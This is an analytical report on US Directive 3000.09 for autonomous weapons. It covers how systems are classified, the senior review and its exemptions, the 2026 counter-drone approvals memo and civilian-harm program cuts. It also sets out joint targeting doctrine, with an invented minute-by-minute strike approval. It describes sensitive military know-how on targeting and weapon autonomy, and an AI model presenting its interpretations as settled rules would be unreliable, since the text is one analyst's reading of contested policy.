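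The definition sets no maximum size for a specific target group. A flotilla of forty boats can qualify, but a single tank that nobody has found yet cannot. The directive's examples suggest asking whether something new could join the group without anyone deciding to add it. "The nine tanks now parked by the bridge" is a closed group, but "tanks in the valley" is open because any tank that drives into the valley becomes a target. A weapon sent against an open group selects its own targets, even if the area is small.

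Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 fits the closed kind fairly well. Quadcopter drones struck airfields deep inside Russia, and Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups. The drones could then identify and prioritise targets with onboard cameras and software, even after losing the radio signal. If each group was a particular set of parked aircraft, the drones were semi-autonomous under the US definition.

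Moving groups of targets make the decision harder. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the swarm may now search for them one by one, and unclear how a commander who approved the original attack could be responsible for an unlawful one that followed.

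At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks could be ten kilometres away in any direction, so the swarm would have to search more than 300 square kilometres. If the drones can recognise only the model of tank, they cannot tell the original tanks from others of the same model. They would then be searching for a type of target, which counts as autonomous operation under the 2023 text. If a reconnaissance drone had followed each tank the whole time, the group would arguably still be intact.

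The directive gives more guidance on what the swarm should do than on how to classify it. A commander who meant to attack one formation may not have intended a search of 300 square kilometres. Because a weapon must stay within its commander's intended limits, the safer reading is that the drones should break off or wait for new instructions.

### Weapons held back by doctrine

Just Security argued in July 2026 that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous systems "by doctrine and policy alone". Its main example is the Altius drone. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator on the loop, which would make it operator-supervised, but the company's chief executive described a stricter practice that would make it semi-autonomous. The article concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the choice to let it act alone.

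Outsiders can't tell whether a weapon is autonomous by looking at its hardware. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator fully performs the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described the drone's possible use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes, and the same hardware could fit either account.

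The word "alone" is harder to defend. The article attributes the restraint on the Altius to "system design and standard operating procedure". If the software prevents the drone from attacking without an operator's consent, a change of doctrine would not be enough to remove the operator from the loop. The evidence about how forces use the drone also comes from the head of the company that sells it, and Just Security warns in the same article that contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

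The directive also makes the practice harder than the argument suggests. A weapon with an autonomous mode that its developers intend people to use is not exempt from senior review just because doctrine calls for asking the operator first. Commanders also need specific approval to modify a semi-autonomous weapon to work autonomously, or to use it that way.

The remaining case is a weapon with an autonomous capability that officials say they do not intend to use. Its category depends on that documented intention, which can change as doctrine changes. The April 2026 targeting doctrine that Bloomberg News reviewed already points towards such a change. Just Security's concern is justified for this kind of weapon.

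### Whether the definitions should change

Despite these concerns, the Just Security article recommends that the department update its definitions rather than rewrite them. It calls for clarifying how narrowly a specific target group must be defined. The article suggests that categories such as "any armored vehicle" may be too broad, but says the directive doesn't draw the line clearly. The 2023 glossary already settles that example with a sentence excluding general classes and types, which the article doesn't mention.

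A clarification would still help with groups that change after an operator has selected them. For example, the department could say that a group remains specific only while someone can tell its members from other possible targets, which would resolve the case of the scattered tanks. But this rule would work better as a limit on use than as part of the definition, because officials classify a weapon long before any formation scatters.

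The article also recommends that the directive address what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step actions. The existing questions cover part of this. An AI agent that only proposes a course of action to a commander fires nothing, so it is not a weapon. An agent that orders other machines to fire is harder to classify.

CSIS has proposed a definition for that case. Any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention would count as an autonomous weapon system, whether it is inside a munition or in the software that commands it. This would cover a program at headquarters that finds a missile launcher, chooses a drone and orders it to strike. If the drone simply flies to the coordinates it receives, the drone by itself isn't autonomous, because it can't select a target. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because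 no operator selected the launcher.

The directive's current text can cover this case if the program and the drone count as one weapon system, which is a sensible reading because they select and engage the launcher together. But the directive doesn't specify whether command software at headquarters is part of the weapon, and a program office that wanted to avoid a senior review could argue that it isn't. CSIS is right that this is a gap, and one sentence in the update could close it.

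CSIS's broader explanation goes too far in saying that the directive should apply to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Software that schedules fuel deliveries to a bomber base could meet that description, and so could a filter that controls which satellite images an analyst sees. There may be good reasons to regulate the filter, but it does not select and engage targets, and the rules for testing weapons would suit it badly.

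Another option is to classify weapons only by what they can do, not by what anyone intends. That would deal with the locked automatic mode, but it would also include the homing missile, which can hit a ship nobody chose if the wrong one enters the seeker's view. Most fire-and-forget missiles might then count as autonomous, and the category would no longer separate weapons that search for targets from weapons that occasionally hit the wrong one.

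The case for keeping the main definitions as they are is fairly strong. They depend on the operator's role, so better software doesn't make them obsolete. The definition of an autonomous weapon system barely changed between 2012 and 2023, apart from losing the word "human" before "operator". Most hard cases concern the edges of the categories, and the directive already allows the under secretary for policy to issue guidance on how to apply it. A working group of officials can also advise a military service on whether a particular weapon needs senior approval. But the directive doesn't require the group to publish its advice, and guidance that stayed inside the department would do little to help the companies, legislators and citizens who, as Just Security argues, need to understand the terms.

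### When a weapon loses contact with its operator

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 directive has no equivalent sentence.

One official, speaking on background, called the new text "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), Horowitz likewise said one aim was clearer language. Whether "clarification" fairly describes the missing rule depends on what the weapon does after the link fails.

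In 2012, US policy allowed a drone to go on to hit a tank its operator had already picked, and it still does. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by AeroVironment, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. If the Spiderweb drones had been American, they could also have met the 2012 rule, because it allowed a weapon to continue against a group of targets that an operator had selected.

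The two texts also lead to similar results for a drone designed to start searching for new targets when its link fails. Under the 2012 rules, such a drone fell outside the ordinary approval route and needed senior approval. Under the 2023 rules, such searching is an autonomous mode, so the drone still needs senior approval unless it qualifies for one of the exemptions for certain defensive and non-lethal uses. The drafters may have thought the old sentence redundant, since a weapon that picks new targets is not semi-autonomous.

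The loss of the 2012 requirement matters more when a drone hunts for a target because of a fault. Suppose a drone is meant to circle or return home if it loses contact, but a software error sends it after the nearest vehicle. The 2012 text required a design that prevented this, and testers could check it by cutting the link and watching what the drone did. The 2023 text covers this only through its general provisions on failures, a category that includes jamming and degraded communications. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but the glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which allows some risk of behaviour that the 2012 text prohibited outright.

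The directive no longer tells designers specifically what drones must not do when they lose the link to a human operator, which is more than a clarification. CSIS calls that link the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share, and enemies attack it by jamming. A department that buys large numbers of drones will want many of them to keep working when the link fails, so program offices should write the old rule into their own requirements and test for it.

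## Getting an autonomous weapon reviewed and approved

Suppose an Army program office wants to buy the loitering munition that searches for missile launchers. Because the munition selects its own targets, it counts as autonomous, and Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve it before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. It must also pass the testing, safety and legal checks required of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

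### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense included a one-page flowchart in the 2023 directive to help officials decide whether a weapon needs the review. The program office answers four questions, and if any answer is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process instead.

1. *Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?* An earlier approval covers a new version only if the new version is not substantially different.
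2. *Does it defend a base with people on it, or a crewed vehicle or vessel, against a fast or massed attack?* The weapon must also be operator-supervised and select only objects as targets. The Phalanx gun is the obvious example, provided its crew can stop it in time.
3. *Does it defend an uncrewed vehicle or vessel?* Again, it must be operator-supervised and select only objects.
4. *Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects?* An autonomous radar jammer would qualify.

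The Army's munition gets four "no" answers on the chart because it is new, chooses its own targets, searches for launchers instead of defending anything, and carries a warhead. So it needs the review. If the officials refuse approval, the chart's final instruction is "Do not develop or field the system."

The Congressional Research Service says the review also covers some semi-autonomous weapons. Under the directive's text, the only semi-autonomous weapons it covers are those that also have an autonomous mode.

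The second and third exemptions are the most disputed. In 2023 the department extended the second to "networked defense", in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the base it protects. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could keep firing with the network down and no supervisor on site. That might save lives during a missile attack, but it might also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. Breaking Defense's reading is doubtful, because the definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to stop it even during a failure such as jamming. A launcher that keeps firing after its only supervisor loses contact would probably not meet that definition.

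The third exemption, for defending uncrewed platforms, is looser. The directive limits the exemption for bases and crewed platforms to local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but sets no such limit for uncrewed ones. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any shot by a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies, has an autonomous cannon and wanders near enemy tanks. The cannon could open fire without any senior official having reviewed it, as long as it aimed at the tanks and not at people, although tanks usually have people inside. An operator would still have to be able to stop it.

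The service that wants a weapon largely answers the four questions itself. It must submit any weapon that requires approval, and acquisition rules should require it to document any finding that a weapon is exempt. But the directive doesn't name anyone outside the service who has to check that finding. In 2023, Human Rights Watch asked for clarity about who determines when a review is necessary, which the directive still leaves unclear.

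### Two approvals

Before formal development, the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, it needs approval from the policy under secretary, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Program offices send their requests to the policy under secretary's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, Horowitz's former office.

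Formal development starts fairly late. For a major program, it begins at "Milestone B", when work moves from maturing the technology to engineering a product. For a smaller one, it begins after the preliminary design review. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which includes laboratory work and field experiments, according to Breaking Defense. Engineers may therefore have built and flown an early version of the munition before the three officials first consider it.

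Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, and the glossary includes prototyping efforts, so an office could not avoid the second review by sending weapons to a unit at war as "prototypes." The directive calls for both reviews when the department will develop a weapon and then field it, which implies that a finished munition bought from a company might need only the second.

### What the officials must verify

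The Department of Defense lists seven criteria for each review:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that controls, doctrine and training let them do so |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to finish an attack within the intended limits, or else stop or ask | Not listed separately |
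| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to them | Not listed separately |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes in use, data and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Testers have assessed performance under those conditions and shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
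| Operator controls | Not listed separately | Trained operators can readily understand them, see the weapon's status, and activate and deactivate functions |
| Training | Not listed separately | Operators and commanders have and use adequate training on what the autonomy can and cannot do |
| AI ethical principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

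The first review mostly covers the design and plans, and the second the evidence. The second list oddly omits the limits on time and area. Those limits remain part of the directive's general policy, and testing is supposed to give confidence that a weapon stays within them. But the officials who approve fielding have no separate duty to confirm that the finished munition stays inside the ten square kilometres its commander chose. A careful program office would include those test results in its request anyway.

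"Realistic conditions" include an enemy who fights back. For the munition, testers would need to try jamming, decoys and perhaps a civilian truck shaped roughly like the target. The amount of testing depends on how bad a mistake would be, so a munition with a large warhead needs stronger evidence than a jammer. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed into the weapon.

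Testing continues after the first operational trials. When programmers change the software, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features and identify any new "operating state", such as an added search mode. The department's director of operational test and evaluation decides how much more testing each new state requires. The Congressional Research Service reads these rules as also covering changes that come from machine learning.

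A software change can also send the weapon back to the senior officials. A modified version needs two new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The directive sets no threshold for this, so the wording of the first approval is important. If the officials approved the munition "against missile launchers in open desert", an update for use in towns would clearly need a new review. If they approved it "against enemy vehicles", the Army could argue that the old approval still applied.

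An autonomous weapon needs a legal review separate from the senior officials' approval, even if it is exempt from that approval. The service that buys or modifies the weapon must have lawyers examine whether it complies with all applicable domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. The department's general counsel also takes part for weapons in senior review. Lawyers at this stage consider the weapon and its intended use, not any particular strike, so a lawful weapon can still be used in an unlawful attack.

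Monitoring may be the hardest criterion to meet in practice. Three of the ten project officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey were unsure about it, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ. A weapon under senior review should not be fielded until questions about monitoring are resolved.

### The working group

In 2023 the department created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the senior officials. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. Its other members represent the two other under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational test and evaluation, and four parts of the Joint Staff, including its legal counsel. All members must be federal employees or serving members of the military, so contractors cannot join.

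The group helps the officials consider the interests of the whole department, but it has no vote on a weapon. When a service asks, the group also advises whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems might come up. Horowitz called it "essentially a clearing house" in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. A program office with a doubtful case, such as a munition with a locked automatic mode, has to ask for this advice, but it can get an answer before it spends years on a design.

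The group seems to have made the process easier to use. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 text required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to approach. Kallenborn also thought the group useful but said a lot would depend on its members.

### Who can waive the review

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Only the three under secretaries and the vice chairman may request the waiver, so an Army program office would have to persuade one of them to ask for it.

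The directive does not define "urgent military need" or limit how long a waiver lasts. Under this provision, the deputy secretary can waive only the paragraph requiring the approvals and the section describing the review. The duties to design for appropriate human judgment, test the weapon and conduct a legal review are in other parts of the directive, so they still apply. A waiver for the munition would therefore only allow the Army to proceed without the three officials' approval.

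### What is public about the reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the 2012 directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." Breaking Defense suggested that either no program had combined the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver. The exemptions make the first explanation quite plausible.

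The department has since stopped giving even that kind of answer. At a January 2023 briefing for civil society groups, an official declined to tell Human Rights Watch and others whether any weapon had gone through the process. That August, a senior department expert told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" but said the details were classified. In September a spokesperson refused, without explanation, to discuss the review "with regard to any particular weapon system".

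The expert's remark suggests that officials had begun to apply the new procedure by the summer of 2023, but it does not show that they approved anything. Other weapons may become candidates for review. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one that could eventually become fully autonomous.

Congress is entitled to more information. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties that the yearly defence authorization acts have placed on the secretary of defense. As already mentioned, the act for fiscal year 2024 requires notice of changes to the directive, and the act for 2026 requires notice of waivers. The act for 2025 requires a "comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems" every year through 2029.

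The annual report could be the most useful of the three because it concerns approved weapons and not just rules. Its usefulness depends partly on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, a term the directive does not define. According to the primer, as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had such weapons or was developing them.

### The counter-drone memo

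On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for equipment that detects or shoots down drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the officials who review these systems must now treat delay as an operational risk. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, set out the main changes in a release that appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*:

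- Lawyers should generally finish a weapon's legal review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- If tests show low or manageable risk, officials should grant interim or conditional approval.
- If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify the secretary's office.

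Anyone who rejects a request must also sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the department's counter-drone task force, according to ExecutiveGov. The release mentions no similar requirement for approvals. For an official who is unsure, refusing is therefore more work than approving.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance dated November 5. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, found that it removed references to a deputy general counsel for the department's unmanned-systems programs, including a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate a "fielding review". Components now send completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser. The changes Vincent reports do not affect the ten-day target or the rule against repeated safety reviews.

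Many counter-drone weapons would not need senior review anyway. If a supervised gun protects a base by shooting down incoming drones, it attacks objects, not people, and fits the second exemption. A jammer fits the fourth. For these weapons, the safety and legal reviews that the memo speeds up are among the main checks before fielding.

Ten days may be enough for lawyers to review a jammer that closely resembles one already in service, but it is a short time to understand a new gun that picks its own targets. The period does not start, however, until the lawyers have the information they need. Sharing safety reviews also makes sense, within limits. If a service approves the gun for a base in empty desert and then moves it to one beside a suburb, stray rounds could now hit houses. A safety officer would have good grounds to call that a material change, even though the gun and its software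 are the same.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced the command, which would be led by a four-star officer and would build and supply autonomous systems for the whole military (Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command is still a plan. According to the National Law Review, the president can establish it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate available authorities, according to the November 30 timetable memo, which Vincent obtained.

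Until then, an office that manages the department's portfolio of unmanned systems has most of the practical influence. It can recommend where money goes, may help decide which drones the Army buys, and is developing a new buying process built around rapid testing and fielding. Its control over other organisations' staff "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces", according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, so that authority does not let it order a drone strike.

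The command could bring the senior officials many more weapons to review. Army guidance of October 1 calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and similar weapons, by fiscal year 2028. Some of these may be semi-autonomous under the directive's definitions. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would also give a similar command its own operational test authority, so the organisation pressing for quick delivery could also run the tests.

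The directive also has a gap here. It requires the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defense agencies and field activities to submit weapons for senior review, arrange legal reviews and certify operators' training. A new command with its own buying powers is not on that list. Its weapons would still need approval, but the update that NSPM-11 ordered should add the command by name.

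Neither the counter-drone memo nor the planned command has been shown to change the human-judgment standard. The department says in its release that the memo does not change existing rules on the operational use of counter-drone systems, and the published accounts of the command are about money, organisation and speed. Officials must still verify the same things about human judgment, possibly in less time.

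### How much the review restrains

Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint". In her view, it helps the United States develop autonomous weapons as long as they meet existing legal rules and ethical principles. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association also thought that the 2023 text was meant to let commanders and project managers go ahead, since they would now know which criteria to satisfy. The critics have further support because the directive bans no type of weapon, its exemptions are broad, and the department has never publicly identified a weapon that the senior officials turned down.

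However, the absence of known refusals is weak evidence, because a program office that expects a design to fail review may drop it or add an operator's approval to it, and the public would not hear about either. CSIS called the senior review under the older text "incredibly rigorous", and the current criteria are demanding if officials apply them seriously.

Defenders of the process can also point out that it makes particular people answerable. If the Army's munition destroys a school bus, an investigator can find out who held the three offices when the weapon was approved for fielding, and ask each of them what evidence showed that it worked under realistic conditions. None of them could say that the decision was somebody else's. This is an advantage over a system in which a weapon passes through dozens of offices and nobody in particular approves it.

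But those officials answer mainly to their superiors and to Congress, since the department won't tell the public which weapons they have reviewed. For an exempt weapon, such as Kallenborn's robot dog, the three officials may never have been involved. The investigator would have to start with the service's own record of why it thought the weapon was exempt.

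## Approving a strike: who decides what, step by step

The senior review in Directive 3000.09 determines whether the Army may field its loitering munition. Each decision to use the munition falls under the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's targeting procedures. The public has only the 2018 edition of those procedures, *Joint Publication 3-60*, by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Later editions replaced it in September 2024 and April 2026, and they may have changed some of the titles and lists.

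### The joint targeting cycle

The doctrine divides targeting into six phases. The joint force commander leads the forces from all the services in an operation. Component commanders under that officer run the air, land, sea and special operations forces.

| Phase | Who decides | What they must be satisfied of |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Joint force commander, within orders from the president and secretary | What the attacks should achieve, which targets come first, and who may approve what |
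| 2. Target development | Joint force commander, or a board acting for that officer | The target serves the objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| 3. Matching weapons to targets | Component commander, advised by weapons specialists | A weapon can produce the desired effect with as little harm to others as possible |
| 4. Commander's decision | Joint force commander or a delegate | The list of targets, in its order of priority, serves the objectives |
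| 5. Planning and execution | Component commander, then the crew | The target still matters, and its location and identity are right |
| 6. Assessment | Commander, advised by intelligence and operations staff | The strike worked, or another is justified |

In phase 2, analysts study the enemy as a system before choosing targets. A missile force, for example, includes launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores and the roads between them. The analysts open an electronic folder for each candidate target. Each candidate then goes through two checks with similar names.

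In *vetting*, the intelligence agencies assess whether the target is what the analysts think it is. This step is optional, and the doctrine recommends saving it for targets that staff could easily mistake for something else or that may also have a civilian use. The agencies' answers do not restrict the commander's authority to attack. They are meant to clarify the risk, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

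*Validation* is mandatory. A board or similar body checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if there are conditions on striking it, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals and schools belong on the no-strike list, which the doctrine does not classify as a target list.

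By phase 4, the components' nominations have become one list in order of priority. The list may contain more targets than the available forces can attack, so staff draw a cut line to show which ones the forces will probably reach. The joint force commander can approve, reject or change the list. Approval covers the whole list, and the 2018 text sets no minimum time for considering each target. An official who says that a commander approved every target may mean that the commander approved every list.

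### Planned targets and sudden ones

The doctrine separates deliberate targeting, for targets that staff already know about and have planned for, from dynamic targeting, for opportunities that arise during the current period, usually 24 hours. For a bridge that aircraft will bomb at 4 a.m., the steps from find to assess mostly confirm decisions people made days earlier, whereas staff have to do nearly everything for an unexpected truck after it appears.

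The same general standards apply to both, but staff may know much less about a sudden target when they attack it. These are the main differences:

| Check | Planned target | Sudden target |
|---|---|---|
| Study of the target | Full folder, built over days or longer | Enough to meet the operational and legal requirements |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Available if the commander wants it | Often too slow |
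| Review by a targeting board | Normal | Operations staff handle changes on the day |
| Choice of weapon | Any suitable weapon in the force | Whatever is close enough |
| Validation, identification and harm estimate | Required | Still required, but in minutes |
| Approval | Joint force commander or a delegate approves the list | Whoever holds engagement authority approves the strike |

Many strikes fall between the two. The Joint Chiefs' publication describes one in Afghanistan in 2003. A task force had already made a target a priority, studied its habits, and used radio broadcasts and posters to tell civilians to keep away from the area. On the night of September 16, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Other sensors were used to check the likely collateral damage, and an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance to fire. Only these last few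 checks took place under time pressure. The account, adapted from an article by officers, reports eight enemy dead and mentions no independent count.

Only the joint force commander may designate a "time-sensitive target", one important or dangerous enough to divert sensors and weapons from other work, so staff cannot shorten the process by calling a target urgent. The commander must accept the higher risk that comes with the designation. The acceptable risk depends on the operation. According to the doctrine, a commander in a major campaign might accept more danger to civilians to hit chemical weapons quickly, while a smaller operation might call for slower, more detailed coordination.

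### Being sure of the target

Under the 2018 text's definition of positive identification, staff may recognise a target by eye, by its electronic emissions, by the signals that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves, or by other physical measurements. The rules of engagement determine how sure they must be. The card that US ground forces carried into Iraq in 2003 required "reasonable certainty" that a proposed target was a legitimate military one. Soldiers without that certainty had to refer the decision to the next higher commander.

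Suppose a drone shows a lorry carrying a long tube, which could be a rocket or an irrigation pipe. If it is a rocket, staff still need to know that the lorry belongs to the enemy and that the enemy hasn't abandoned it. Identifying people is harder because a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer.

Besides positive identification, doctrine requires "combat identification", which means characterising the object accurately enough to support a decision to fire. The crew must do this before the attack and keep checking the identification until the attack is over. If the sensors lose a truck in a tunnel, for example, its identification is no longer valid.

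Agreement among several sources can also mislead. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Together, the reports indicated that someone was there but did not establish that it was the enemy.

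### Estimating and weighing the harm

Collateral-damage estimation is a standard method for predicting harm to civilians and their property. Trained and certified staff estimate the damage each weapon under consideration would do to the target's surroundings, based on factors such as the target's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall. If a large bomb would destroy a neighboring house, they can propose a smaller missile, a different direction of attack or a later hour.

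The estimate holds only for the conditions that staff put into it, and the Joint Chiefs warn that small changes can have unexpected effects. It also depends on staff identifying the target correctly. If they have labelled a clinic as a barracks, they may leave the patients out of the count.

The person who approves a strike must use the casualty estimate to make a legal judgment about proportionality, the law of war's rule against excessive harm to civilians. Two expected civilian deaths would very likely be excessive in a strike on an empty supply truck, but might be lawful if the target were a launcher about to fire at a city. No formula converts a target's military value into a number of lives, and joint doctrine rules out deciding on casualty figures alone. The approver has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the target's military value, using the information reasonably available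 at the time.

### The civilian-harm rules and staff in 2026

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) sets further rules for reducing, investigating and reporting civilian harm, and carries out a statute requiring such a policy. A separate action plan from August 2022 was meant to supply the staff and tools, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of fiscal year 2025. Another statute requires the department to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

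The instruction was still in force when the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May, but the department had lost much of its ability to follow it. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the program. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but commands had already reassigned staff, stopped funding a new database of civilian harm and stopped holding steering committee meetings. The center had 40 people in January 2025, according to The Intercept (2026), and the Department of War (2026) counts nine at the end of the fiscal year, seven civilians and two service members. Some commands kept part of their own civilian-harm staff.

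Even before the cuts, fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign lead offices for the actions until December 2024. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction. According to a commentary in Just Security, the report shows that the department is breaking its policy and federal law. The center's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The under secretary for policy told the inspector general that reviews of the center and the policy were under way, but did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance with the statutes.

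Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (August 2026) reports that the backlash could lead to a partial restoration of what was cut. It also reports that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, but the United States was fighting a war with Iran in that period, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the cuts.

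Losing the staff and money does not change what the law requires of the person who approves a strike, but officials at the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the inspector general that it reduces readiness and increases the risk to missions. A commander with ten minutes to decide relies on work that others did beforehand, including work on where civilians live and why earlier strikes went wrong.

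### Who may give the order

The joint force commander can keep target engagement authority, delegate it to a component commander, or let an officer further down use it within set limits. For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs recommend delegating it to the command post that has the best information and a direct link to the crew. The officer there can decide faster, but may know less about the politics of the war or what another unit is doing nearby.

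The secretary of defense or the president must review a planned attack on a "sensitive target", meaning one where the attack carries a high risk of collateral damage, poses a diplomatic or environmental danger, or is likely to cause a public outcry. Combatant commanders normally define the threshold in their plans, orders or rules of engagement. A target can be both sensitive and time-sensitive, such as a ballistic missile site beside a town, and then the need for speed conflicts with the need for a senior decision.

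The commander's lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews whether the choice of targets and weapons is legal and explains the rules of engagement. Under the doctrine, the lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. In practice, the advice may strongly influence that decision, because a commander who ignores a warning will find it hard to claim later that the problem was unforeseeable.

It is less clear how much a lawyer can add in half a minute. The Cove suggests a five-question script for Australian lawyers in its fictional 90-second case. The first question is whether the available evidence shows a lawful target "independent of the AI", and the last is what the lawyer would ask with ten more seconds. A US staff could adopt a similar script without changing policy.

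### One strike from detection to order

In this invented case, the joint force commander has already designated mobile missile launchers as time-sensitive targets. The duty officer at the air operations center may approve an attack on one if staff expect no civilian casualties. Any other attack needs the air component commander's approval. The times and limits are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | Human decision |
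|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Software flags a vehicle under trees in a drone's video | An analyst decides that it may be a launcher and reports it |
| 14:02 | Another drone is watching a road 15 kilometres away | The officer in charge of sensors decides to move it |
| 14:06 | The second drone shows launch rails and an enemy crew loading a missile | An intelligence officer decides that this amounts to positive identification |
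| 14:08 | Staff find no entry for the site on the no-strike list | An operations officer decides that the target is valid under the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| 14:10 | An estimate for a large bomb predicts deaths in a farmhouse | The duty officer decides against the bomb and asks for another option |
| 14:13 | A specialist proposes a small missile from an armed drone nearby | A certified analyst decides that the new estimate, of no civilian casualties, is sound |
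| 14:14 | The lawyer reads the identification and the estimate | The lawyer decides to advise that the attack is lawful if the farm track stays empty |
| 14:16 | The duty officer weighs the remaining risk against the danger from the missile | The duty officer decides to approve the attack on that condition |
| 14:17 | The crew receives the order and repeats it back | The crew decides whether the order is clear enough to follow |

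Only the decision at 14:16 is the approval. It took the duty officer about two minutes and relied on the judgment of at least six other people, whose work the officer had no time to repeat. At 14:10 the officer could also have referred the request to use the large bomb to the air component commander. Choosing a smaller weapon was faster because it kept the decision at the lower level, and in this case it was also safer for the family in the farmhouse.

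The crew must keep using its judgment after it receives the order. If a tractor turns onto the track at 14:18, the condition no longer holds and the crew has to wait. If the launcher starts to leave while the tractor is still there, the crew may ask the duty officer for a new decision, but it cannot drop the condition on its own.

Software could speed up most of the steps in the table. If it took over the identification at 14:06 and the estimate at 14:13, a human would still approve the strike at 14:16, but that decision would rest on fewer human judgments.

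### Permission given in advance

Air-defence crews often have no time for sixteen minutes of staff work, so commanders give them permission beforehand by setting a weapons control status for a given area and period. Under *weapons hold*, crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

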